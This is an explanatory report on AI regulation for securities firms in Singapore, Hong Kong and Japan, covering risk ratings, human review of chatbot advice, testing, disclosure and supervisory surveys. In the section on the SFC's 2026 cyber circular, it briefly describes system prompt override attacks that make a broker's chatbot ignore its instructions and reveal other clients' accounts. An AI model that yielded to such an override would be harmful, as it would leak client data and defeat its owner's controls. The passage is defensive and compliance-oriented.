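The second and third rows use the same model, and a wrong reply that reached a client would do the same harm in both. Only the reliance differs, and that moves the tool from medium to high. If the broker follows the banks' practice, a colleague of the developer can review the version that drafts replies, but independent reviewers have to test the version that sends them. The broker would also need to replace the adviser's check. It could block replies that recommend a specific product, send complaints to a person, and have staff read a sample of conversations every day.

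The low reliance score in the second row is justified only if the adviser checks each draft properly. If an adviser approves 200 drafts a day in a few seconds each, the broker relies on the model almost as much as if the replies went out directly. The broker can look for this by recording how often advisers change a draft. If they almost never do, either the drafts are excellent or advisers aren't reading them, and the broker should find out which before it leaves the score at 1.

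The first row illustrates ASIFMA's objection to using complexity to rate risk. The meeting summariser gets the lowest possible scores for impact and reliance, but is still rated medium because it runs on a language model. ASIFMA argued that complexity is an unreliable measure of risk that will quickly become outdated and could discourage harmless uses. In its view, risk depends on how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what could go wrong.

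Complexity still matters, though, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes its faults easier to miss in testing than those of a simple formula. But a fault in a meeting summary does little harm, however hard it is to find. A firm could therefore use impact and reliance to decide how strict the controls should be, and complexity to decide what kind of testing the tool needs.

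### Controls from design to replacement

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, the draft's controls cover data management, fairness, transparency and explainability, human oversight, third-party AI, evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management. Firms should apply the relevant controls in proportion to the rating.

Most of the work on the chatbot that replies directly to clients comes before launch. The broker would check that the chatbot's source documents are current, since last year's fee table could produce a confident but wrong answer. It would ask the chatbot the same questions as different kinds of client to see whether, for example, older people are told about different products. It would also have to decide what to tell clients about the AI and which records to keep so that it could explain a reply six months later.

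After launch, the broker would need to track how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, set an error rate at which it switches the chatbot off, and repeat the main tests whenever the model, the documents or the instructions change. For the meeting summariser, a list of approved users and a reminder to check the summaries might be enough.

Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* judged the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but still expected many firms to need major compliance work. Less prescriptive guidelines can still require this work because MAS leaves the method to each firm, which has to work one out, write it down and be able to defend it.

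The last part of the guidelines concerns the firm's capabilities. In practice, a broker needs at least one person who can judge from a test report whether the tests were sound, and someone to cover when that person is away. ASIFMA supported training or suitable AI knowledge for boards and senior managers. The adviser who approves the chatbot's drafts also needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

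### Suppliers' AI

Financial institutions are accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). ASIFMA had proposed narrower guidelines that would cover only AI that a firm itself procures, leaving out AI that suppliers use in their own operations or in delivering a service.

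A broker that buys a chatbot has procured AI, but one that hires an outside call centre whose staff use an AI tool to draft answers has bought a service. Under ASIFMA's limit, the call centre's tool would fall outside the guidelines, although a client could get the same wrong answer. A firm could also take AI out of its own inventory by outsourcing the whole task. MAS's position keeps AI used in outsourced services within the guidelines.

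ASIFMA's practical point is still strong, because almost every supplier now uses AI somewhere and a broker cannot test, or even list, all of it. It is reasonable to hold a broker accountable for a call centre's answers, but probably not to expect it to run the full set of controls on the call centre's software. The broker can sample the answers, require the call centre to disclose its AI tools and report changes, and keep the right to end the contract. A small broker will struggle to get even these terms from a large cloud company, as it would in Malaysia.

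### Legal weight and what MAS learns

As with MAS's other Guidelines, breaching these is not an offence but can lead to closer supervision. Linklaters described the draft as containing detailed controls that firms "must adopt". That isn't strictly correct, but it shows how firms that depend on MAS's good opinion are likely to treat the controls.

Binding law can also apply to many of the same failures. An adviser must have a reasonable basis for a recommendation to a retail client, whether a person or a model produced it. A licensed fund manager must have a risk management framework suited to the nature, scale and complexity of the assets it manages. If a firm used an untested model to sell unsuitable funds to hundreds of clients, MAS could enforce the law and treat the guidelines as a reasonable guide to what a careful firm would have done.

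None of the four expectations MAS announced requires a firm to notify it of an AI system. The firm keeps its own AI inventory and provides it only if MAS asks. A Malaysian broker must tell its regulator before launching a major technology service, but MAS's AI guidelines don't require a Singapore broker to tell MAS before launching a client chatbot.

MAS's Notice on Technology Risk Management is binding and requires a firm to tell MAS within one hour of discovering a serious system failure or security breach, and to send an analysis of the causes within 14 days. The duty covers failures of critical systems and security incidents that severely disrupt the firm or materially affect its service to clients. A crash of the order system would usually qualify, but a chatbot's poor advice probably would not unless the firm had classed the chatbot as a critical system.

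MAS therefore depends on inspections and thematic reviews, which the inventory should make quicker. An inspector can pick three high-rated tools from the list, ask for the test reports and compare them with what the tools do. The inspector can also ask staff what they use and look for tools missing from the list. A missing chatbot would be stronger evidence about the firm's controls than a well-kept entry.

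### A small fund manager

Xinhua and Tan both report that firms can adapt the guidelines to the nature and scale of their AI use. Some of MAS's other guidance depends on firm size instead. For example, its Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct generally exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff from the detailed expectations. Under the AI guidelines, a fund manager with eight staff that lets AI choose its investments might have to do more about AI than a much larger one that hardly uses it.

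Under the draft's annex on proportionality, a firm needed only basic policies if it did not use AI as an integrated part of its business processes. The annex gave summarising research papers as an example of a use that was not integrated.

A fund manager with eight staff might use AI in three ways. Its analysts ask a public chatbot to summarise research papers. It buys AI-generated market sentiment scores from a data supplier and uses them in the model that sets how much of each share to hold. Its broker uses AI to route its orders.

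The first use would need a short policy, which might list the approved chatbots, ban staff from entering client data and tell analysts to read the original before relying on a summary. The scores would need more controls because the portfolio depends on them. The manager would list and rate them, test whether they improve its decisions, watch for sudden changes, and decide how to invest if the supplier's service failed. It could do much of this in a spreadsheet, with one partner responsible and an outside specialist checking the tests once a year.

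The broker's routing is the hardest of the three because the manager didn't buy the AI and can't inspect it, but the AI affects the prices the manager's investors get. The manager already has to seek the best available result when it places clients' orders, so it can compare the prices it receives with those from other brokers. Measuring the result instead of the model is realistic for a firm of this size.

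ASIFMA thought the annex's boundary between integrated and non-integrated AI was unclear. It pointed to a footnote suggesting that life cycle controls might still apply to AI that was not integrated. Another footnote treated high-risk uses as integrated, but it was unclear whether low-risk AI inside a business process could avoid the heavier treatment. ASIFMA also questioned the research example, since a summary that ends up in client material is more than a private reading aid. For firms with little or no AI, it wanted MAS to present the expectations as illustrations.

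Some of ASIFMA's requests conflict. It asked what "materially dependent" meant, but also warned MAS against definitions or thresholds that would limit firms' own judgement. A large firm can manage without a precise definition because it has lawyers and can ask MAS. An eight-person firm might prefer a crude rule that it could apply quickly. ASIFMA's roughly 150 members include many large international firms, and some of its main requests, such as relying on a global committee or inventory, would not help a firm with one office.

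MAS responded publicly in general terms, keeping the proportionate approach, leaving each firm to assess how best to meet the expectations, and allowing more time. In March 2026, an industry consortium working with MAS also published a handbook on AI risk, with case studies that a small firm could adapt. The manager still has to judge how much is enough, and will learn whether MAS agrees only if MAS inspects the firm.

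### The taskforce on AI-driven cyber risk

The guidelines cover firms' own use of AI, but attackers use AI too. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce. Tan describes its purpose as strengthening the sector's collective resilience to emerging risks from frontier AI models, the most capable ones available. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) reported that MAS was also preparing supervisory expectations on resilience to quantum computing.

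A firm that fully follows the AI guidelines could still lose client records to an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in its software. The main protection against this is ordinary security, such as strong login checks and quick software updates, which MAS already requires in a binding Notice on cyber hygiene. If AI lets attackers exploit a newly published flaw within hours, a firm that takes two weeks to install the fix may no longer be acting fast enough, even though the text of the Notice has not changed.

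The taskforce's industry partner represents banks, so brokers and fund managers outside banking groups will probably learn of the taskforce's conclusions indirectly. The conclusions are still relevant to these firms, which often run the same software as banks but have far fewer people to keep it up to date.

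## Hong Kong: the 2024 circular on generative AI language models

Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, and it took effect immediately. The circular is much narrower than Singapore's guidelines, because it covers only language models used in a firm's regulated business, and it is also more specific. The SFC generally treats using a language model to provide clients with investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and expects extra safeguards for these uses. The most demanding is that a person checks the model's output before the client sees it.

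### Which firms and which models

The circular applies to licensed corporations, companies that hold an SFC licence to deal in securities, give advice, manage funds or do other regulated business. As A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* explains, it covers firms that offer services powered by a language model and firms that use another company's product built on one, so a broker that buys a chatbot is covered too.

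The circular applies beyond investment advisory services, although Freshfields described it as being about AI in that area. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) gives automated trading services and asset management as further examples of activities the circular covers. A predictive model that decides how to split up a large order is outside the circular because it isn't a language model. The SFC's Code of Conduct already had rules on electronic and algorithmic trading that applied to such systems.

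The SFC had seen firms use language models to answer clients' enquiries, summarise information, write research reports, inform investment decisions and write code, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). It was concerned partly because the models are so easy to use that a firm can offer one to clients without data scientists, and may therefore skip the testing that a specialist would have insisted on. Clients may also trust the replies too much because they read as if a person wrote them.

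### The four core principles

The first principle makes senior managers responsible for a language model from its design or purchase until the firm stops using it. They need policies, controls and suitably qualified people to oversee it. The responsible staff in business, risk, compliance and technology should together understand AI, data science, model risk and the firm's line of work. A firm can delegate tasks such as testing to another company in its group, but it remains responsible for complying with the rules.

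The second principle, AI model risk management, covers most of the technical work. If a firm develops a model, the people who build it should, where practicable, be separate from those who test, approve and monitor it. The firm should validate the model before approving it and again after any material change, and document the results. It should also test the whole system from the client's question to the final reply, because a chatbot's content filter could delete the risk warning from an otherwise correct answer. After launch, the firm should watch for drift, a gradual decline in the model's performance, especially after a big change in the market or the addition of new data.

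Under the third principle, firms should protect the model and its data against attack. Attackers may try to extract confidential information from the training data or make the model give wrong answers. Firms should encrypt non-public data, according to DataGuidance's *Hong Kong*, and look for biases in training data that could materially affect how they use the model.

The fourth principle concerns third-party providers. A firm should choose them carefully and keep monitoring them. It should also assess whether a provider's breach of privacy or copyright law could affect the firm's service, and plan for what happens if the provider's service stops. The SFC accepts that a firm may learn little about how a large developer manages its models. In that case the firm should assess the developer's risk management as far as practicable, and decide for itself whether the model performs well enough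 for the intended use. Some open-source models have no identifiable provider, so the firm has to rely on its own testing.

Firms can apply the circular's requirements in proportion to the risk. A language model that helps staff draft internal emails needs far less attention than one that discusses shares with clients.

### Advice, recommendations and research

Whether a use is high-risk depends on what the client receives. High-risk uses include a broker's chatbot telling a client which fund to buy and a broker sending clients research reports written by a language model. The SFC's wording does not clearly cover a fund manager who uses a language model to help choose a fund's investments, because no advice reaches the investors, though a bad choice could cost them more than a bad chatbot reply would.

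The SFC's wording allows for such cases. It introduces the high-risk category with "generally speaking" and asks senior managers to identify other high-risk uses based on the harm a wrong output could do to clients. A careful fund manager would probably classify the investment model as high-risk, but one that wanted less work could argue that it isn't, because a portfolio manager makes the final decision.

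Firms should take four extra measures for a high-risk use.

The first is to validate and monitor the model's factual accuracy, and improve it to a level that suits the use. The SFC did not set a minimum accuracy rate. A broker might accept almost no errors from a chatbot that quotes fund fees, since the correct figure is in a document, but errors would be much harder to define in a paragraph about the outlook for bank shares.

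The second is to have a human in the loop, who checks the output for factual accuracy before it goes to the user. This suits research reports, which an analyst would normally read before publication, but works badly for a live chatbot. If clients asked a broker's chatbot 2,000 questions a day about what to buy, and an adviser needed three minutes to check each draft reply, the checks would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 advisers working full time. Clients would also no longer get instant answers.

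Clifford Chance notes that the SFC may be flexible about the human check, depending on how the AI is used. A broker could also avoid the problem by limiting its chatbot to matters such as fees and account balances, and passing any question about what to buy to an adviser. That works only if the chatbot recognises such questions. "Is now a good time to get into property shares?" is easy to spot, but a client who asks for the five funds with this year's best returns may also treat the answer as a recommendation.

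The third measure is to test whether the model answers consistently when the wording of a question changes. A broker could write 40 typical questions, phrase each in five ways and compare the 200 replies. If the model calls a bond fund suitable for "someone who retires in two years" but unsuitable for "a person who will stop work in 24 months", the broker has found a fault that asking each question once would have missed.

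The fourth is disclosure. Any client interface that uses a language model should prominently state that the client is dealing with AI and that the output may be inaccurate. For high-risk uses, the client should see this notice at every interaction, since a single notice at account opening is easy to forget. Repeating it costs the firm almost nothing, though clients may soon stop reading it.

Debevoise points out that a firm should keep testing and monitoring a high-risk model even if a person checks every output. Otherwise, if the model got worse, reviewers would have more mistakes to catch and would probably miss some.

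### Buying a model off the shelf

A firm that only sets the basic parameters of an off-the-shelf product doesn't have to meet the circular's expectations for model development. It still has to validate, approve and monitor the product, and the high-risk measures still apply if it uses the product to advise clients.

The exemption is narrow. Clifford Chance lists fine-tuning (further training on the firm's own examples), retrieval-augmented generation, content filtering and connecting external tools as model development. A broker that buys a finished chatbot and sets the length of its replies still counts as a buyer. If it then connects the chatbot to its library of fund documents so that the replies cover products it sells, it becomes a developer under the circular, even if it does not alter the model.

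Many useful client tools need a connection to the broker's documents, because a general language model doesn't know the broker's products. The broker then has to test how the system finds documents as well as what it writes and, if practicable, have someone other than the builder approve the system. At a firm with one programmer, that person might be the compliance officer or an outside consultant.

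### Telling the SFC

In the circular, the SFC reminded firms of an existing duty to report changes and did not create a special filing for AI. The duty comes from the Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules, which are legislation and bind firms directly. Under section 4, a firm must notify the SFC in writing of certain changes within seven business days after they occur. These include significant changes in the nature of the firm's business and in the types of service it provides.

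For a new AI tool, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The firm decides whether the tool is a high-risk use, which it normally is if the tool gives clients recommendations, advice or research.
2. If so, the firm discusses the plan with the SFC, preferably while it is still designing the tool. This step is voluntary.
3. The firm decides whether the tool significantly changes its business or the services it offers.
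4. If it does, the firm sends the notice within seven business days of the change, which would usually be the launch.

Step 3 is the hardest because the rules contain no numerical test of what is significant. A share-dealing broker that has never given advice and launches a chatbot to recommend funds is clearly offering a new type of service. A research house that starts using a language model to draft its reports could argue that its clients receive the same service as before. Clifford Chance does not separate these two cases and describes firms that intend to deploy a high-risk use as subject to the notification requirements. A firm in doubt has good reason to notify, since a short notice takes less effort than a dispute with the SFC over what counts as significant.

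The SFC invites brokers to talk early because they can notify it after launch. A Malaysian firm has to notify before it launches a major service, but a Hong Kong broker that launches on a Monday could send its notice on the Wednesday of the following week. By then the chatbot may have advised hundreds of clients. Early discussion lets the SFC raise objections while the broker can still change the design cheaply, and Debevoise presents it as a way to avoid "potential adverse regulatory implications". It would also be a good time to ask how flexible the SFC will be about the human check. Skipping the discussion doesn't breach the Information Rules.

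### Existing duties and new expectations

Clifford Chance describes the circular as guidance on how firms can comply with their existing obligations when they use language models, while Debevoise repeatedly uses the word "requires" to describe what it says. Both readings are understandable, because much of the circular restates binding duties, to which the SFC has added more specific expectations.

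| Subject | Before the circular | What the circular added |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable advice | The Code of Conduct already required firms to make sure their recommendations suited the client | A person checks a model's advice before the client gets it |
| Staff and controls | Firms already needed adequate resources, procedures and competent staff | A list of the AI skills needed and the stages of a model's life to oversee |
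| Testing | Guidelines on online advice platforms already covered the testing of algorithms | Tests of the whole system and of differently worded prompts |
| Disclosure | Online platforms already had to explain their automated advice | A prominent AI warning, which high-risk tools repeat at every interaction |
| Outside providers | Firms already remained responsible for work they delegated | Specific checks on the provider of a language model |
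| Notice to the SFC | The Information Rules already required notice of significant changes | A link between that duty and high-risk uses, and an invitation to talk early |

The SFC's existing conduct rules matter most in enforcement. If an unchecked chatbot sells unsuitable funds to 300 retired clients, the SFC can rely on the suitability rule, which applies whether a person or a machine made the recommendation. The circular makes the firm's defence harder, because the firm can no longer plausibly say it didn't know that language models invent facts or that someone should have checked the chatbot's output.

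The position is less clear if a broker skips the human check and no client suffers. The circular isn't legislation, so the SFC would have to show that the broker's controls were inadequate under the Code of Conduct, or that the broker was no longer fit and proper. The SFC said it would be pragmatic in judging compliance, since some firms would need time to change their procedures, but it did not say how long this approach would last.

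### The 2026 circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks

On 2 June 2026 the SFC issued another circular, about attackers who use AI. Its main concern was frontier models, according to the SFC press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026). The Paypers' *Hong Kong SFC warns firms on AI-driven cyber threats* reports that the SFC cited a 27% rise in cyber incidents in Hong Kong, from 12,536 in 2024 to 15,877 in 2025. These totals cover incidents of every kind across the city, so they don't show how many involved AI or how many hit brokers.

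The SFC addressed the circular to all licensed firms, including virtual asset trading platforms, but directed it mainly at those platforms and at internet brokers, because thieves can empty their client accounts remotely. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also lists the depositaries that look after the assets of SFC-authorised funds among the firms most affected.

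Most of the circular is about ordinary defences, but part of it builds on the 2024 principles. Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats* explains that firms should also protect their own language models against adversarial attacks, data leakage and system prompt override. In a system prompt override, an attacker writes a message that makes a chatbot ignore its owner's instructions. For example, an attacker may try to override a broker's instruction that its chatbot never discuss other clients' accounts. The broker should cover such attacks in its cybersecurity framework and incident response plans.

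The SFC also repeated its reminder about the Information Rules. A firm that overlooked the reminder in 2024 has now had two.

According to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the circular signalled that the SFC may review how well firms have prepared. Such a review could show whether firms follow the third core principle, on cybersecurity and data, but probably not whether their chatbots give good advice, which needs different tests. The SFC also plans a cybersecurity framework with basic requirements for all licensed firms and stricter ones for those at higher risk.

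### What the SFC has learned since 2024

The SFC has not published any results from its inspections of firms' AI, or a thematic review of how firms apply the 2024 circular. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many firms with high-risk uses have a person check the output, or how many have sent a notice. The SFC may know more from routine inspections and private discussions with firms.

The Securities and Futures Commission has published a survey of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong, conducted in July and August 2026, according to *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026), a report in the mainland Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报. Thirty per cent of the institutions were using AI agents in their operations and another 25% were testing them. They used agents mainly to find information, prepare documents, develop software and run operational processes,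 and for some trading-related activities. Ninety per cent had connected AI tools to their internal systems, and 95% expected to deploy AI faster over the next 12 months.

The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of the 20 institutions, so 30% probably means six of them. The survey covered 78 of Hong Kong's more than 3,000 licensed corporations, or less than 3%, and those 78 belong to large groups that are likely to be ahead of the rest. The firms described their own practices, and the SFC did not check a sample of chatbot replies as part of the exercise.

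Another survey suggests that agents are less common across finance. The research arm of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance found that 13% of financial institutions used agents and 56% planned to, as 信報's *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* reported in Chinese. The fieldwork ran from January to July 2026, according to 东方财富网's *香港金融服务业人工智能应用* (2026), so most of it came before the SFC's. The SFC also chose only large institutions. The institutions surveyed most often named explaining the output and disruption to operations as challenges in using agents, both at 54%, followed by accountability at 49%.

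The SFC plans to issue guidance on AI agents, drawing on its survey and on trials in a regulatory sandbox. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, said on 2 November 2026 that it was impractical for people to review every intermediate step an agent takes, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). She suggested that firms first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes and surveillance. Advice to clients, portfolio decisions and trade execution would need stricter safeguards.

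Her list goes further than the 2024 circular's high-risk category, which did not name portfolio decisions or trade execution. If the SFC includes it in the guidance, a fund manager whose AI chooses investments could no longer easily argue that its use is low-risk. Until the guidance comes out, the circular still applies to agents built on language models, including its expectation that a person checks advice before the client receives it.

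Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用* reported that Eric Yip, the SFC's executive director for intermediaries, also wants to rethink how to protect investors when AI is involved in sales, account opening and advice. That could eventually affect the conduct rules. Kelvin Wong, the SFC's chairman, said in October 2026 that boards and senior managers should know where their firm uses AI, what judgements it makes and what risks it brings. A firm would need something like an AI inventory to know this, although Wong did not ask for one by name.

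### Banks that sell securities

The SFC addressed its 2024 circular to licensed corporations, not to banks that sell funds or shares from their own branches under the supervision of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA). The SFC's Code of Conduct still applies to those sales, so a bank's chatbot, like a broker's, must not recommend unsuitable funds. If a bank owns a separate broker with an SFC licence, that broker must follow the circular.

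The HKMA has its own AI guidance for banks. Under its 2019 high-level principles, the board and senior managers are accountable for AI, and banks should validate their models, be able to explain them, keep records for audit and manage outside suppliers. In August 2024 it added a circular on generative AI and consumer protection, which covers accountability, fairness, disclosure and data privacy. Banks should tell customers when a service uses generative AI and, where possible, let them opt out and deal with a person.

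A customer who asks about funds therefore gets fairly similar protection from a bank and from a broker. The main difference is that the SFC sets four measures specifically for investment advice, while the HKMA's guidance covers all kinds of banking. A group that runs one advice tool for both its bank and its broker would find it simplest to apply the SFC's four measures and the HKMA's opt-out to both.

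More than three-quarters of these banks were using or piloting AI by November 2025, according to the HKMA's *Keynote Address at the Hong Kong FinTech Week 2025* (2025). On the day the SFC issued its cyber circular in June 2026, the HKMA also wrote to all banks about AI-powered attacks, so a group with both banking and securities businesses received two letters on the same subject.

The HKMA also runs a sandbox where firms can test generative AI in a controlled setting. It launched the sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, and at first admitted only banks. The first trials ran from early 2025 until October that year. The HKMA then shared the practical lessons with every bank in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), including how to prepare data, fine-tune models and evaluate their output. For the second group, it chose 27 uses from more than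 60 proposals, according to AASTOCKS's *HKMA Announces 2nd Cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox*.

Brokers and fund managers could join from March 2026, when the HKMA, the SFC and the regulators of insurance and pensions expanded the scheme and renamed it the GenA.I. Sandbox++. The HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA sent their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) to the responsible officers of all licensed corporations as well as to banks. Under the Insurance Authority's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox++* (2026), participants get early feedback from supervisors on their own project. For a broker planning a high-risk chatbot, this is a more structured version of the early discussion the SFC recommends.

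The next group, announced in August 2026, focuses on AI agents. It has 30 financial institutions and 27 technology companies testing 36 uses, according to *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026). The Hong Kong Government said that the processes under test include customer onboarding, payments, insurance claims and customer interactions, and that some pilots would use AI to oversee the actions of other AI.

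Those examples do not include investment advice or share dealing. If few of the 36 uses involve either, the trials will give the SFC plenty of evidence about agents that open accounts and process claims, but little about the activities for which Leung wants the strictest safeguards.

### Complaints about cost

Law firms mostly liked the circular's clarity, and Debevoise expected regulators elsewhere to copy parts of it. Their main complaint was the cost of compliance. DigiconAsia pointed to the cost of hiring and training staff, the time legal departments would spend on the rules, and the added cost of human review and continuous testing for high-risk uses. Debevoise thought some firms would need significantly larger compliance budgets.

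The SFC says firms can match their effort to the risk. This helps a broker that uses a language model only to summarise documents, but it helps a small investment adviser much less, since advising clients is its whole business and almost any client tool it builds will be high-risk. A large bank can spread the cost of testing a chatbot over a million customers, while an adviser with 200 clients may decide it's cheaper to keep answering them by phone. That may be reasonable if the adviser couldn't have tested the tool properly, but clients of small firms may then wait longer for any benefits.

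Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong’s new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* expected the circular to affect AI suppliers that the SFC doesn't license. Brokers need information about how a supplier tests its model, and may want the supplier to promise compensation if it breaks privacy or copyright law. As in Malaysia and Singapore, a small broker may not get such terms. The SFC allows for what is practicable, so a broker can go ahead with incomplete information, but it remains accountable for the output and in effect carries any risk its supplier won't accept.

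Small banks may have similar trouble with agents. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper in November 2026, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. Joining the sandbox could give some of them technical help and a supervisor's opinion, but the HKMA and its partners choose which projects to admit and turned away more than half of the proposals for the second group.

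## Japan: existing law and a discussion paper on AI

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) supervises securities firms' use of AI under existing laws, mainly the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, and has written no AI rules for them. Its discussion paper explains how those laws might apply to AI. The paper has less force than Hong Kong's circular or Singapore's guidelines, and the FSA wrote it partly to persuade cautious firms to use more AI.

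The FSA published the first version, *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025), in March 2025. It then spent half a year discussing AI with firms and other experts, and in March 2026 it issued a revised version in Japanese, 金融庁's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026). (金融庁 is the agency's Japanese name.)

### What 130 firms told the FSA

The FSA surveyed financial firms in October and November 2024, and more than 90% of the 130 that answered were using AI of some kind. IOSCO's industry survey of the same year found 49%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the FSA counted older tools, such as software that turns scanned forms into text, and about 40% of its respondents were banks and other deposit-takers.

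Securities firms, fund managers and advisers made up a little over a tenth of the sample, so probably about 20 firms. The FSA did not publish separate results for them because the number of respondents varied between sectors and it found no significant differences. The survey was also voluntary. It is therefore decent evidence that AI was common in Japanese finance, but weak evidence about its use by brokers in particular.

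Generative AI had spread quickly inside firms. Over 70% let ordinary staff use it widely, and similar shares used it to summarise, translate or proofread documents. Around 40% used it to search internal material such as staff manuals. Clients rarely dealt with it directly. Some call centres used it to help staff, but a person nearly always judged the output first. A few financial technology companies, however, gave clients life-planning advice straight from a model.

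This changed within a year. By late 2025, firms were launching or planning narrow services for clients. One had introduced an avatar that used generative AI to answer enquiries and handle changes of address.

### What held firms back

About half of the firms said they did not have enough good data. One connected a language model to its internal documents but got no improvement, because outdated rules were still in the files. Another pointed out that old versions of a document can outnumber the current one, which makes a wrong answer more likely.

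Just over 40% found it hard to choose outside suppliers. Firms also struggled to explain what their models did, which affected staff as well as clients. One firm worried that its branches would ignore an AI-generated list of sales prospects if it gave no reasons. Another had added a column of reasons to its list.

Most firms thought generative AI had made problems with personal data worse. Cost was also a problem because suppliers usually charge by use, and managers couldn't predict the bill or the benefit. Many firms wanted the FSA to clarify how existing rules applied, above all on personal data, followed by IT governance, model risk and cybersecurity.

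### How existing law applies to AI

The FSA describes its stance as technology-neutral, so a rule applies whether or not a firm uses AI. The 2026 version of its discussion paper discusses several problems that a broker might face.

| Situation | Existing rule | Answer in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a fund to a client | Conduct rules on solicitation | The usual definition of solicitation applies, case by case |
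| A broker gives recorded client conversations to a group company that is building its AI | Limits on sharing non-public information within a group | An exception for maintaining IT systems also covers development, if the firm prevents leaks |
| Data scientists can read conversations that may contain inside information | Duty to control inside information | Access alone does not prove that controls are poor |
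| Staff enter client data into a supplier's model | Personal information law | The firm must supervise the supplier as a contractor and check that it won't train on the data without instructions |

The second answer is the most useful because, without the exception, a broker might have to remove all non-public information from thousands of conversations before its own technology subsidiary could use them.

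The FSA's answer on solicitation is much less helpful. It takes solicitation to mean approaching a specific person to draw them into a transaction. If a broker's app opens a chat window and tells a client that a certain bond fund would suit her savings, that looks like solicitation. It is less clear whether the app is soliciting if she asks it to compare two funds and its reply favours one. The distinction matters because the duty not to solicit clients with unsuitable products applies only where there is solicitation. The FSA says firms should first specify what the AI does and how it approaches clients, and that the FSA may later consider how far the AI influences investors and how much sales staff are involved.

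Other rules are easy to apply. Neither a salesperson nor a chatbot may tell a client that an uncertain investment is bound to make money. Inspectors still find people making such claims, including in recent sales of emerging-market bonds. Firms told the FSA that they were considering filters to block them. A filter can easily catch "guaranteed profit", but it might miss "it's hard to see how you could lose on this one".

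### Failing to adopt AI as a risk

In the paper's introduction, the FSA warns that firms that ignore AI may fall behind and, in the medium to long term, struggle to provide good services. It compares AI with the internet, which hardly anyone thought suitable for financial transactions 30 years ago because it was slow and insecure. The FSA also thinks small firms could gain a lot, since they can use a ready-trained language model without hiring people to build one.

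The FSA had reason to think Japanese firms were too cautious about AI. It cites government research in which a markedly smaller share of people in Japan than abroad thought existing laws made AI safe to use. It also argues that firms shouldn't expect AI never to make mistakes, because people make them too.

The argument is stronger for internal tools than for advice tools. A broker that is slow to adopt a document summariser loses money, but its clients lose little. Clients bear most of the loss if the broker rushes out a poor advice tool. Early adoption also doesn't guarantee a benefit. According to a foreign report mentioned in the FSA's own discussions, 95% of companies' generative AI trials had not reached regular use.

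### No new duties, no high-risk class, no notice

The FSA says the paper does not set out what supervisors will look for or what firms must do. The paper discusses many problems, but firms do not have to solve them all before using AI. Unlike the SFC, the FSA does not classify investment advice as high-risk or expect a person to check every recommendation. Unlike the SC in Malaysia, it does not use the paper to require notice before a launch. The paper mentions lists of important models as one possible control but does not require an AI inventory.

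Law firms have treated the discussion paper as a source of governance advice anyway. Within months of its release, Fukuoka and Yamamoto (2025) used it as the basis for their advice to financial institutions in *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI*.

A firm that is unsure about the law can ask the FSA's FinTech Support Desk, which had handled 2,603 enquiries by December 2025, some of them about AI. The desk doesn't reply in writing, so a broker that wants a written answer about its chatbot has to use a separate government procedure. The FSA also says it will avoid intimidating firms when an innovative project goes wrong, and will deal with problems through discussion.

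This approach follows wider government policy. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the government adopted a national AI plan under it that December. The Act sets no AI rules for brokers. Under the government's policy, ministries deal with AI in their own sectors through existing law and guidance, and turn to new legislation only where they can't expect firms to manage a problem voluntarily. The FSA says that if it found a serious gap, it would therefore look first at revising principles and guidelines.

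### The public-private forum and AI agents

The FSA held an AI forum with firms, AI developers, academics and other authorities from June to December 2025. According to FSA's *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), the revision drew on what participants said there. Besides the legal answers, the forum produced a collection of ways to make client-facing AI safer. When the FSA presented the new version to brokers in April 2026, it grouped them into four areas, according to FSA's *Main Topics Raised by the Financial Services Agency* (2026):

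- design and testing before launch, such as starting with routine paperwork before moving on to financial transactions;
- explanations to clients, such as a chat that pauses until the client shows that they have understood;
- monitoring, such as keeping conversation logs and checking whether the AI favours certain products;
- governance, such as stricter review for client-facing uses than for internal ones.

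These are examples of what firms were doing or considering. A broker that follows none of them breaks no new rule, but failing to test a chatbot could still count against it under the existing duty to manage its systems properly.

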